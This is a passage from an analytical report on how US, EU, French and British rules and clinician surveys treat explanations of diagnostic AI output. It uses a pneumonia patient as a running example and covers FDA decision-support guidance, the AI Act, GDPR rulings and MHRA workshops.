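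| Data | Enough about the data for a clinician to judge whether they represent her own patients | Software or labelling | System |
| Validation | Results of clinical studies, including groups in which performance is untested or varies widely | Software or labelling | System |
| Knowns and unknowns | Relevant facts about this patient, and any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs | Software output | Case |

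Only the last item concerns the individual patient, and it is the only one the FDA wants in the output itself. The others could go in a manual. Read literally, even the last item might not amount to a case-level explanation, since a warning that our patient's white cell count is missing doesn't explain the 60%.

The FDA's commentary goes further, advising developers that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see "how the logic was applied for the patient", for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. All its model examples do this in some way. A program that suggests treatments for kidney failure shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria for each option. Another ranks chemotherapy drugs and identifies the clinical studies that most closely match the patient. A third suggests follow-up for people with chronic lung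 disease, based on their age and how far they walk each day. It compares the patient with similar people in its database and shows how many days of step counts are missing.

One of the FDA's negative examples is especially informative. The imaginary developer has trained an algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites to suggest what to do after a woman's annual mammogram. It works from her medical record and the radiologist's report. The developer has stated the program's purpose, users and patient population, and clinicians have time to review its advice, yet the FDA classes the program as a device for three reasons:

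- The clinician cannot tell which information the program takes from the record or the report.
- She lacks details of the development and validation data, such as their spread across sites, breast density and ethnicity, so she cannot judge whether the results apply to her patients.
- She gets no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

The third reason effectively requires a case-level explanation, or something very close to one. Because the FDA weighs the three failings together, the example does not show that the missing variables alone would have disqualified the program from the exemption. But a second negative example, a program that ranks treatments for depression, also fails partly because it does not identify the studies that best match the patient. A developer who wants the exemption would be unwise to provide only system-level information.

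The form of the explanation can depend on how the program works. MYCIN's HOW command would largely meet the patient-specific item, because it displayed the rule that had run. For a machine learning model, a display of "key variables" would probably be some kind of feature attribution, so it matters whether the attribution is faithful, meaning that the displayed variables really drove the output. None of the six items requires the developer to show this. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need usability testing, which could establish whether clinicians understand the display but not whether the display is accurate.

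The FDA also wants developers to avoid information overload by putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available. This is sensible, but it leaves developers to decide which facts matter most, and they may not choose the ones that would cast doubt on the output.

### Why urgent decisions fail the test

Software that supports urgent decisions cannot gain an exemption by explaining its recommendations. The FDA reasons that a clinician doing a critical, time-sensitive task is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a suggestion because it came from a machine. This bias can lead a clinician to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. The FDA considers it stronger in emergencies because clinicians have too little time to consider other information.

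The same calculation can therefore be regulated in one program and not in another. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, as long as the clinician can review its basis. If the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device that the FDA will oversee. A sepsis alarm is also a device, no matter how clearly it shows the basis for its alerts.

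It is harder to say whether our patient's case is too urgent for the exemption. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a list of test and treatment orders for adults with symptoms of pneumonia, provided it also meets the review criterion, so pneumonia is not automatically too urgent. But a man with a fever and low oxygen might also be developing sepsis. The FDA has still not said when a decision counts as time-critical, as Covington, another law firm, notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), and this is a large gap for software used in emergency departments.

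Explanations can still help in emergencies. A doctor might glance at an alert for five seconds and see that it was based on a mistyped oxygen reading. The FDA holds only that a developer cannot count on such a glance as a substitute for regulation, which seems right.

### What changed from the 2022 guidance

The FDA's 2022 guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion, which covers supporting or providing recommendations. In the 2026 version, the FDA moved urgency to the review criterion. Covington considers the practical effect small, because the agency still regulates software for urgent decisions. The move does clarify the objection to urgent advice, which is now that nobody has time to check it. The FDA apparently made the change in a hurry. The National Law Review pointed out that the text of 6 January still tied urgency to the third criterion in at least one place. The FDA reissued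 the guidance on 29 January, deleting a reference to time-critical decisions on two pages to remove the inconsistency.

A more substantial change concerns software that gives one answer. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a consultancy's comparison of the two versions, finds that the FDA now reads the third criterion less strictly and permits single recommendations more explicitly. The FDA still holds that software which provides a specific diagnosis or directive fails that criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the FDA will exercise "enforcement discretion", which means that the software is still legally a device but the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against it.

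The FDA allows a differential diagnosis, meaning a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, to contain a single entry when the other diagnoses are "highly improbable". The program must still let the clinician review the basis for that entry. If anything, she needs the explanation more, because the screen no longer shows her the alternatives. Somebody has to judge that the alternatives are highly improbable before she sees anything, and if the program wrongly dismisses them, it will look decisive even though it is mistaken.

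Developers had also complained about the review criterion. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) says the disclosures that the 2022 guidance seemed to require were virtually impossible to provide, and that developers could not tell how much they had to reveal without giving away proprietary information. Under the 2026 guidance, developers should summarize the method at a level of detail suited to the user, which gives them some latitude, but trade secrecy does not justify leaving out the basis altogether.

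### Two systems for the same patient

Suppose a hospital gives our patient's physician a program that compares symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values with published guidelines. The program receives the patient's symptoms and vital signs but no white cell count, and it ranks pneumonia first, followed by acute bronchitis and heart failure. A second program reads his chest X-ray and gives the same list.

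| Criterion | Program using symptoms and laboratory values | Program reading the chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met | Not met |
| Medical information only | Met | Not met |
| Recommendations to a professional | Met, since it gives a ranked list | Met, since it gives a ranked list |
| Reviewable basis | Depends on what it shows | Cannot change the result |
| Outcome | Exempt if it explains itself and the decision is not urgent | Device |

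The first program could qualify for the exemption by showing which of the guideline's criteria for pneumonia the patient meets, naming the guideline's version, and stating that it had no white cell count. Its labelling would have to cover the system-level items. If it displayed only the three diagnoses, the physician could not review their basis and the program would be a device. Small changes to its inputs could also make it a device. A nurse's single oxygen reading is medical information, but the FDA treats hourly readings as a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern is a device.

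The developer might also replace the guideline with an opaque model trained on hospital records. The exemption does not rule this out, since machine learning is among the methods that the FDA expects developers to describe. But accepted medical sources must support the relevance of each input. The model of intensive-care deaths that relied on visits from a priest would probably fail this requirement, even if its developers honestly disclosed the variable.

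Explanation does not affect whether the second program is a device. The FDA's examples include software that ranks possible diagnoses based on the size, shape and appearance of an abnormality in an image. The agency classes it as a device because it analyses a medical image and so does not work from medical information in the statute's sense. Under the guidance, we can assume that an example meets any criterion the FDA does not mention, and the FDA does not mention the review criterion here. The software would therefore still be a device even if a heat map or written rationale let a clinician fully review its basis.

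The same shadow on the lung can count as an image or as medical information, depending on who found it. If a radiologist reads the X-ray and reports a shadow at the right base, the first program may use her report without becoming a device. It may generally also use the results of an authorised image-reading device, if it keeps to that device's approved labelling. The physician would then see that the diagnosis rested partly on a shadow that another program had reported. The explanation would be faithful, but it would not show how that program's opaque network had found the shadow.

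### Whether device review requires reasons

The X-ray reader has to go through the FDA, but the guidance does not require it to give reasons for each result. The six items are recommendations for earning the exemption, and the FDA states that the guidance does not address which other rules apply to software that counts as a device.

Other, more limited evidence also suggests that there is no general duty to explain each result. Amann and colleagues found no such duty in the FDA's position in 2020. Two years earlier, the agency had authorised the eye-screening program IDx-DR, which reports only a positive or negative result. But IDx-DR is not advisory, and the FDA may want more from a product that a clinician is supposed to question. Reviewers could also still ask for an explanation if they thought a particular device unsafe without one. The exemption and its guidance establish only that classifying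 a product as a device does not by itself create a duty to explain each result.

This gives developers a strange set of incentives. Those who make guideline-based programs have a strong legal incentive to show the program's reasoning, which is fairly easy to do, while those who make image readers, whose reasoning is much harder to follow, gain nothing under the exemption by explaining it. The arrangement is easier to defend if explanation and official review are alternative safeguards, but it does little to satisfy anyone who thinks a physician must have reasons in order to answer for her decision.

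### Source attributes in electronic health records

A separate federal rule required information about predictive tools whether or not they were medical devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is widespread because health care providers need certified records to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, as the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having certified records.

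ONC's HTI-1 rule required developers to supply "source attributes" for any predictive tool they included in a certified record system. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the definition of such a tool covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Developers did not have to include predictive tools, but if they did, they had to give users enough technical information about performance to judge for themselves whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid and effective.

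ONC also called these disclosures an "AI model card". In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared them to a nutrition label. The comparison is apt because source attributes describe the system as a whole, much as a nutrition label is the same on every packet of a product. Our physician could learn from them how a pneumonia model had performed in tests, but not why it gave this man 60%.

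In December 2025, ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would abolish the requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy on AI. A lack of demonstrated benefit is not evidence that there is none, though clinical utility is a reasonable test for any disclosure. A model card might help most when a hospital is choosing what to buy, rather than when a doctor is seeing a patient.

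ONC is removing this requirement. Its final rule was published on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, rather than the 34 ONC had proposed, but it keeps the proposed cuts to decision support. According to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the revised criterion drops every source-attribute requirement, including those for tools that apply published evidence. It also drops the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

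Commenters on the wider package warned that deregulation would move work from developers to health care providers, who would have to verify what their software could do and negotiate to keep useful functions. They also feared that developers might bring back the missing functions as paid extras. ONC answered that customers are probably already paying for these functions and might now see what each one costs. A hospital that wants source attributes, such as how a model performed, will often have to require them in its contract. The National Law Review advises developers of predictive tools to check their contracts, any applicable FDA requirements and anti-discrimination laws.

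The repeal does not change the FDA's exemption or remove any right to a case-level explanation, since HTI-1 never created one. Developers who want a predictive tool to be exempt from device regulation still have good reason to describe its method, data and validation, information that overlaps with what a model card was meant to provide. Hospitals lose more from the repeal if the tool is a device or if its developer ignores the FDA's non-binding advice.

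### The August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI makes it easy to attach a fluent written rationale to any diagnosis. On 18 August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). It contains 26 questions in five categories: assessing risk, testing a device's competence before it goes on sale, monitoring it afterwards, keeping files on the underlying models, and AI agents. Neither explanation nor the clinician's responsibility has its own category.

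The FDA does consider the clinician's role when it assesses risk. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) describes two scales. One measures how strongly a tool directs its user towards an action, or whether it takes the action itself. The other measures the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) places purely informational outputs, such as a health risk score, at one end of the first scale and fully autonomous actions, such as prescribing a drug, at the other.

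A 60% figure on its own would count as informational, so the risk would depend mainly on the harm from a missed pneumonia or an unnecessary treatment. "Start antibiotics now" would score higher on the first scale. A written rationale is harder to place on the scales. It might help the physician notice a mistake, which would make an incorrect output less dangerous. It might also persuade her to accept the output, in which case the tool would influence her decision more strongly even without giving an instruction. The two scales help frame the question of which effect is larger, but answering it would require measuring both.

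The company behind a general-purpose model could file information about it with the FDA for other companies to use when they build devices. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The company selling the device would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, and could not blame the model's supplier for missing evidence. This does not settle whether the physician or the manufacturer would be responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

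The FDA asked for comments by 19 October 2026. Crowell & Moring report that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before it goes on sale, in return for closer monitoring afterwards. If it did, the first patients would depend more heavily on clinicians to catch errors, because monitoring finds them only once the device is in use. Those clinicians would have a stronger claim to an explanation than clinicians whose system had already been shown to work well, provided that the explanation helped them tell good advice from bad.

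## European and British rules on explaining diagnostic AI

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption for decision support software. Its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, adds requirements for "high-risk" AI to the medical device rules that manufacturers already have to meet. Articles 13 and 14 concern what the hospital and the clinician must be able to understand, and Article 86 gives some patients a right to an explanation of a decision about them. Articles 13 and 14 do not go as far as requiring diagnostic systems to explain their outputs, and Article 86 does not cover most diagnostic software, although writers on medical AI often cite these articles as proof that European law requires such explanations.

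### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first applies when a product law listed in Annex I, such as the EU's regulation on medical devices or its regulation on diagnostic tests, covers the system and requires an independent check before it is sold. For devices, this usually means approval by an outside assessor called a notified body. The second applies when the system has a use listed in Annex III, such as identifying people from biometric data or triaging emergency patients.

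Most diagnostic software takes the first route. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the vast majority of AI-based devices, including software for diagnostic imaging and decision support, need assessment by a notified body and are therefore high-risk. A lawyer quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) puts the threshold at roughly Class IIa, the second-lowest of the four risk classes for devices. Simple Class I devices, which manufacturers can certify themselves, are not high-risk. Freyer and colleagues therefore overgeneralise slightly when they describe all medical devices as high-risk, though their description is nearly accurate for software that suggests a diagnosis.

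Trade associations tried to have AI requirements apply to medical devices only through the device regulations, and the European Parliament proposed an amendment to that effect. According to Taylor Wessing, the final compromise of May 2026 left the amendment out, so manufacturers must satisfy both the AI rules and the device regulations.

### What the hospital and the clinician must be able to understand

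Article 13 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to inform the "deployer", which in our patient's case is the hospital. Under the text in force, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (European Commission, *Article 13*). Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system in use, such as our patient's physician (European Commission, *Article 14*). Both articles contain many qualifying words.

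| Provision | What the provider must supply or make possible | Qualifying words | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13(1) | Enough transparency to interpret the output and use it appropriately | "appropriate type and degree" | Left open |
| 13(3)(b)(ii) | Instructions stating tested accuracy and what may affect it | None | System |
| 13(3)(b)(iv) | Instructions describing any ability of the system to help explain its output | "where applicable" | Describes a case-level feature |
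| 13(3)(b)(v) | Instructions stating performance for particular groups of people | "when appropriate" | System |
| 14(4)(a) | Understanding of capacities and limitations, and ability to monitor for faults | "as appropriate and proportionate" | Mostly system |
| 14(4)(b) | Awareness of automation bias | The same | System |
| 14(4)(c) | Correct interpretation of the output, taking account of available tools | The same, and "for example" | Left open |
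| 14(4)(d) | Ability to disregard or override the output | The same | Case |

Freyer and colleagues conclude from these articles that medical systems must either use inherently interpretable models or come with post hoc explanations. The wording they quote from Article 14 matches the Commission's 2021 proposal rather than the text in force. The proposal required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, while the final text requires them to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". The proposal also required them to take account "in particular" of the available interpretation tools, which the final text mentions only as an example.

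Their conclusion would be doubtful even under the older wording, because a physician can understand what a system is good and bad at from system-level information alone, and a duty to take account of the available tools does not require anyone to build one.

Article 13 also seems to distinguish between interpreting an output and explaining it. Every deployer must be able to interpret the output, but the instructions have to cover a system's ability to explain it only "where applicable", which suggests that not every high-risk system needs that ability. To interpret the 60% in our example, the physician might need to know that it is a probability of pneumonia, how many test patients with that output had the disease, and whether the system performs worse on images from some machines, all of which a manual could include.

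Article 14 offers a better argument for the stricter reading, because it requires that overseers can monitor a system for anomalies and unexpected performance. A clinician using the Mount Sinai model could hardly have noticed from its output and an accuracy figure that it depended on the X-ray machine. If only a case-level explanation would reveal such a fault, an authority could decide that an "appropriate" degree of transparency includes one. But Article 14 also allows the provider to leave some oversight measures to the hospital, which might instead check the system's results on each machine every month. So the Act does not require explanations for every system, though it could require them for some.

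*Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide from the appliedAI Institute, describes explainability techniques as one of several practices that can help providers comply with Article 13. This description seems accurate.

Neither article requires an explanation to be faithful. The closest requirement is that the instructions be "complete, correct and clear". A manufacturer would break this rule by writing that a heat map shows the reasons for a diagnosis when it does not, but could probably comply by making a weaker claim about the map. The provider must also enable clinicians to remain aware of automation bias, but a warning in the manual might be enough, even if it did not reduce anyone's reliance on the system.

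### When the rules start to apply

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to systems that are high-risk under Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to medical devices and other Annex I products from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

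Many systems will not have to comply even then. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to the Omnibus, a system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before that date. If a manufacturer first sold our X-ray reader in 2027 and never significantly changed its design, a private hospital could install a new copy in 2031 without Article 13 or 14 applying to it. Developers update most software regularly, so the number of exempt systems will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and these may include systems made for state-run hospitals.

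For devices, the two articles may also change before they take effect. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where device law already gives equal or better protection, and the Commission must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027. Amann and colleagues noted in 2020 that the device regulation is vague about transparency. This vagueness makes it harder to argue that the regulation already gives protection equal to Article 13. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make the device regulations the main rulebook for medical AI. Lawmakers have not yet adopted it, and if they do, the duties owed to clinicians will depend largely on the text they adopt.

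### Article 86 and the patient

Under Article 86, a patient can ask the hospital for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The European Commission's *Article 86* page gives the text, which sets four conditions:

1. The hospital took the decision on the basis of the system's output.
2. The system is a high-risk system that Annex III lists, other than under its point 2, which covers critical infrastructure.
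3. The decision has legal effects for the patient or affects him in a similarly significant way.
4. He considers that it had an adverse impact on his health, safety or fundamental rights.

The first condition does not require the decision to be automatic, so the right can cover advice that a clinician reviews. The second condition excludes most diagnostic software.

Suppose our 71-year-old goes through a triage system before he sees the physician. The nurse types his oxygen saturation as 97% instead of 91%, and the software rates him as non-urgent. She sends him to the waiting room, where he gets worse for four hours. He could ask the hospital to explain. It might tell him that the nurse saw the software's rating before she chose his category, and that the main reasons for the decision were a normal heart rate and a normal oxygen reading. This would be useful because he could then find out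 that the oxygen reading was wrong.

The hospital could say this without a feature attribution. Article 86 requires it to explain its decision and the system's role in it, which is easier than explaining the system's calculation. But if the nurse simply adopted the rating, the rating was the main element of the decision, and an explanation that left out the reasons for it would not be very meaningful. The hospital may therefore need to know more about how the system produced its advice when the clinician adds little to it.

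Suppose instead that the triage goes well, but the X-ray reader estimates the patient's probability of pneumonia at 5%. The physician sends him home, and he turns out to have pneumonia. This mistake could be worse than a four-hour wait, but Article 86 gives him no right to an explanation. The article covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which does not include software that diagnoses disease from X-rays. The reader is high-risk as a medical device under Annex I. National laws on consent or medical records might still help him.

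| | Chest X-ray reader | Emergency triage system |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | Annex I, as a device that needs a notified body | Annex III, and Annex I as well if it is such a device |
| Articles 13 and 14 apply from | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027, or possibly 2 August 2028 if it is a device |
| Patient's claim under Article 86 | No | Yes, though less certain if it is a device |

The entries for triage are uncertain because many triage systems may also be devices. Eglovitch reports that, under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a triage system that is a device needing outside assessment would be high-risk under Annex I. The wording of Article 86 favours the patient if a hospital argues that this removes the right to an explanation, since the article covers systems listed in Annex III and makes no exception for those that another annex also covers. The Omnibus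 also provides for systems that fall under both annexes, but only to settle which approval procedure the provider should follow.

Other products are difficult to classify. Software that moves suspicious X-rays to the top of a radiologist's list sorts images, but in an emergency department it may well decide which patient gets treated first. Manufacturers may also sell several functions together. According to Osborne Clarke, another law firm, the draft guidelines would allow such a combination to count as a single system, and the whole system would be high-risk if one module served a use in Annex III. A hospital that bought the X-ray reader as part of a triage platform might then owe patients explanations that it would not owe if it had bought the reader separately.

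These differences have no obvious medical reason. Triage often relies on a few vital signs, which a nurse can easily explain, while the network that reads the X-ray is much more opaque. Commentators can easily miss that Article 86 covers only the systems in Annex III. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) states that the Act gives patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations. It notes that many clinical systems will be high-risk because they are medical devices, but does not mention the Annex III limit.

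The starting date of Article 86 is also unclear. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply. However, the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a patient would probably struggle to use the right before 2 December 2027.

### Data protection law and advice that a clinician reviews

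The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains an older right that does not depend on either annex. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and Article 15 entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved. Ankolekar points out that most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision. She calls this a paradox, since the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation.

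In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice made it harder to argue that a score is not an automated decision because someone else formally makes the final decision. Its *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21) concerned a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and roughly how it worked, but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not the agency, had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in her protection, because the agency would not have to explain a decision it had not made, and the lender could not explain a score it did not understand.

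A patient could make a similar argument about a hospital that relies on an opaque system. But the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case, and the lender apparently had little else to go on. Our physician has examined her patient and can look at the X-ray herself. Agreeing with the system 98% of the time would not prove that she drew strongly on it, because a careful physician will often agree with an accurate system. Regularly accepting the output before opening the image would be stronger evidence. The patient's right under *SCHUFA* might therefore depend on how the physician works, which would be hard for the patient to find out.

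If the right does apply, the Court's February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) describes what the person should receive. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the company considered part of the explanation a trade secret, it had to give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

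The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation, which the AI Act never does explicitly. The Court also suggested that a suitable explanation could tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual, like the one for our patient's oxygen reading. The developer can produce it by changing one input and running the model again, so it is a true statement about the model. The equivalent for an X-ray is much less clear, because there is no single number to change.

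Patients might still be unable to use such an explanation. Ankolekar cites a policy brief in which between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty with the health information they need. She proposes telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is, where it is known to perform badly and what the alternatives are, and checking whether they can answer questions about this information. Most of it does not explain why the system produced its output. It would help patients choose a treatment more than it would help them contest a decision.

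The reform package that included the Omnibus also contains proposals to amend the GDPR. These are not yet law, and the Parliament and the Council are still negotiating them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### France's rule of 2021

France adopted a more explicit rule before the AI Act. A bioethics law of August 2021 added Article L.4001-3 to the public health code. The article covers medical devices whose algorithms have learned from very large amounts of data, when a health professional uses them for prevention, diagnosis or care. It would not cover a rule-based system like MYCIN.

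The article creates three sets of duties. Professionals must make sure that the patient knows the device is being used and, where appropriate, what interpretation results from it. They must themselves know that the device is processing patient data, and must have access to that data and to the results. The designers must ensure that the algorithm's functioning is explainable to its users.

Our physician is a user, so the developer of the X-ray reader would have to provide her with an explainable system, without the qualifications in Articles 13 and 14. But the requirement concerns how the algorithm functions, and a good general account of this might be enough. On that reading, the developer would not have to give her the reasons for the 60%. The patient would learn that the hospital had used AI and what it had found, but the article does not give him a right to know why the AI reached that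 result. French law therefore explicitly requires explainability, but does not clearly require an explanation of the result in each case.

### Britain's explainability workshop

Great Britain is outside the AI Act. Its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it studies real products to work out how to regulate them. On 18 March 2025 the programme held a virtual workshop on explainability for people from the health service, government, industry and universities. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports what participants said and states that it is not a formal policy position.

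The participants agreed that different users need different explanations. Developers have to find and fix faults, and regulators need evidence that a system is safe. Clinicians want to know whether a suggestion fits accepted medical practice, and most patients want the decision explained in ordinary language. The report suggests that explanations of the whole model suit regulators and that explanations of individual cases are more relevant to clinicians. Participants recommended that the MHRA consider developing separate criteria for each group, and suggested that a standard template for manufacturers' written explanations could help.

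They also warned that information overload can make clinicians less confident, though they thought too little explanation can lead to blind trust. They proposed a short summary that lets the user open further detail when she needs it. This sounds sensible for a busy emergency department, but the developer still chooses what goes in the summary, which is also a weakness of the FDA's similar advice. Participants insisted that a system should make clear which data sources it had left out, and the summary could quite easily include this.

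Workshop participants were less confident about the explanation methods. They observed that SHAP and LIME, another feature attribution method, rely on models that need their own explanations, which is close to Durán and Jongsma's objection to post hoc methods. The participants proposed comparing several methods to see where they agree, and checking the results against what clinicians find plausible. Disagreement would be a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because methods that share an assumption can share a mistake. Checking against clinicians' expectations can show whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it accurately reflects how the model works.

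The report is useful as a record of what informed people were worried about, but it does not give the number who held each view. The workshop did not test whether any explanation improved a decision, so the report's claims that explanations build trust and expose errors are opinions. The report is also inconsistent about whether accuracy and explainability conflict. The academics present described a tension between performance and explainability, but one of the conclusions the report lists from earlier MHRA work is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth.

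Existing British guidance does not require full explainability. The report cites BS/AAMI 34971:2023, a standard on managing the risks of machine learning in devices, which says that explanations should include the weight of each feature where possible. If a system is too opaque to explain fully, the manufacturer should justify this and reduce the risk in other ways. A manufacturer could therefore follow the standard with a system that reads X-rays without giving reasons for its output, if the justification and the other safeguards were good enough.

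The MHRA included the workshop's recommendations in its report on the Airlock pilot and says they will inform the work of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare. Workshop participants considered the need for explanations high at present because of public distrust and the urgency of detecting bias, but some suggested that patients may need less explanation as systems mature.

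## Surveys and interviews: what clinicians say they need beside a prediction

Researchers have been asking physicians what they want from an advisory program since the days of MYCIN. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports the answers of 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a tutorial on medical AI at Stanford University in August 1980 and completed a questionnaire beforehand. To check whether these volunteers were unusual, Teach and Shortliffe also wrote to 149 randomly chosen physicians who taught at Stanford's medical school or practised nearby, none of whom signed up for the tutorial. Sixty-one replied.

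The questionnaire listed 15 demands that a physician might make of an advisory program. Respondents rated each one on a five-point scale, from strongly disagree (−2) to strongly agree (+2). The table gives the average scores for eight of the demands.

| The program should... | Average score |
|---|---|
| Be able to explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
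| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Explanation came first and perfect diagnosis second to last, but this does not show that physicians cared more about reasons than about accuracy. A physician who thinks it unreasonable to demand that a program never be wrong might still insist that it be right 95% of the time, and no statement on the list covered high but imperfect accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe nevertheless concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was.

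The highest-rated statement was also fairly mild. It required only that a program be able to explain itself, as MYCIN did when a physician typed WHY. Physicians could agree with it strongly without wanting an explanation for every patient. Teach and Shortliffe went on to recommend explanations that are "understandable and persuasive", but an unfaithful explanation can easily be both.

Physicians who sign up for a tutorial on medical AI are probably keener on it than most. The registrants had higher expectations of advisory programs than the other group, but they made similar demands, so recruiting from the tutorial probably does not explain why explanation came first. The tutorial itself had some effect. Among the half of the participants who answered again afterwards, the average demand score was 0.72, compared with 0.44 before, although the order of the demands stayed the same. The lecturers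 were researchers who built such programs, and they may have taught their audience to ask for more.

Other biases are harder to rule out. Everyone in the survey had some connection with Stanford, most of the comparison group never replied, and the researchers chose the 15 statements to reflect design questions that already interested people in their field.

### Interviews about actual explanations

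More recently, researchers have tended to show clinicians a prediction and ask what they think of it. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, gave intensive care and emergency clinicians hypothetical scenarios in which their unit used a predictive tool, and found that clinicians' ideas of a good explanation sometimes differed from those of machine learning researchers. Three later studies give more detail about which explanations clinicians like.

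Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked 10 clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to each review 10 real patients with COVID-19, along with predictions of whether they needed to be admitted. The clinicians saw three explanations for each patient: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree that a method called AraucanaXAI fits to similar cases, and one from a Bayesian network, a model that links findings by probabilities. They rated how easy each explanation was to understand and how much it helped them decide. SHAP scored highest on both and the Bayesian network lowest, even though the network is interpretable by design.

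Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. They showed participants a prototype that uses seven blood values to estimate the risk that a patient's heart failure will suddenly get worse. Everyone saw the same patient's prediction explained with a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals, and an Anchors rule, which lists a few conditions that are enough to produce the prediction. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first. Ten ranked the rule last, though two liked it best.

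Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, watched five psychologists use a tool at a Danish online clinic. The tool uses a patient's questionnaire answers to suggest which of four conditions to treat: depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The patients were invented, but the psychologists did this kind of screening as part of their job and made up more than half of the clinic's screening team.

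These studies are small, and there are few like them. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies. Almost half of those studies did not evaluate their explanations, and only 11% relied on feedback from health professionals.

### What clinicians ask for with each prediction

Taken together, the interviews suggest six things that clinicians want to see for the patient in front of them:

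1. The findings that drove the prediction, including those that counted against it.
2. Normal ranges for those findings, and how they have changed over time.
3. How confident the system is.
4. What information the system did not have.
5. Whether the prediction fits guidelines or accepted practice.
6. What to do next.

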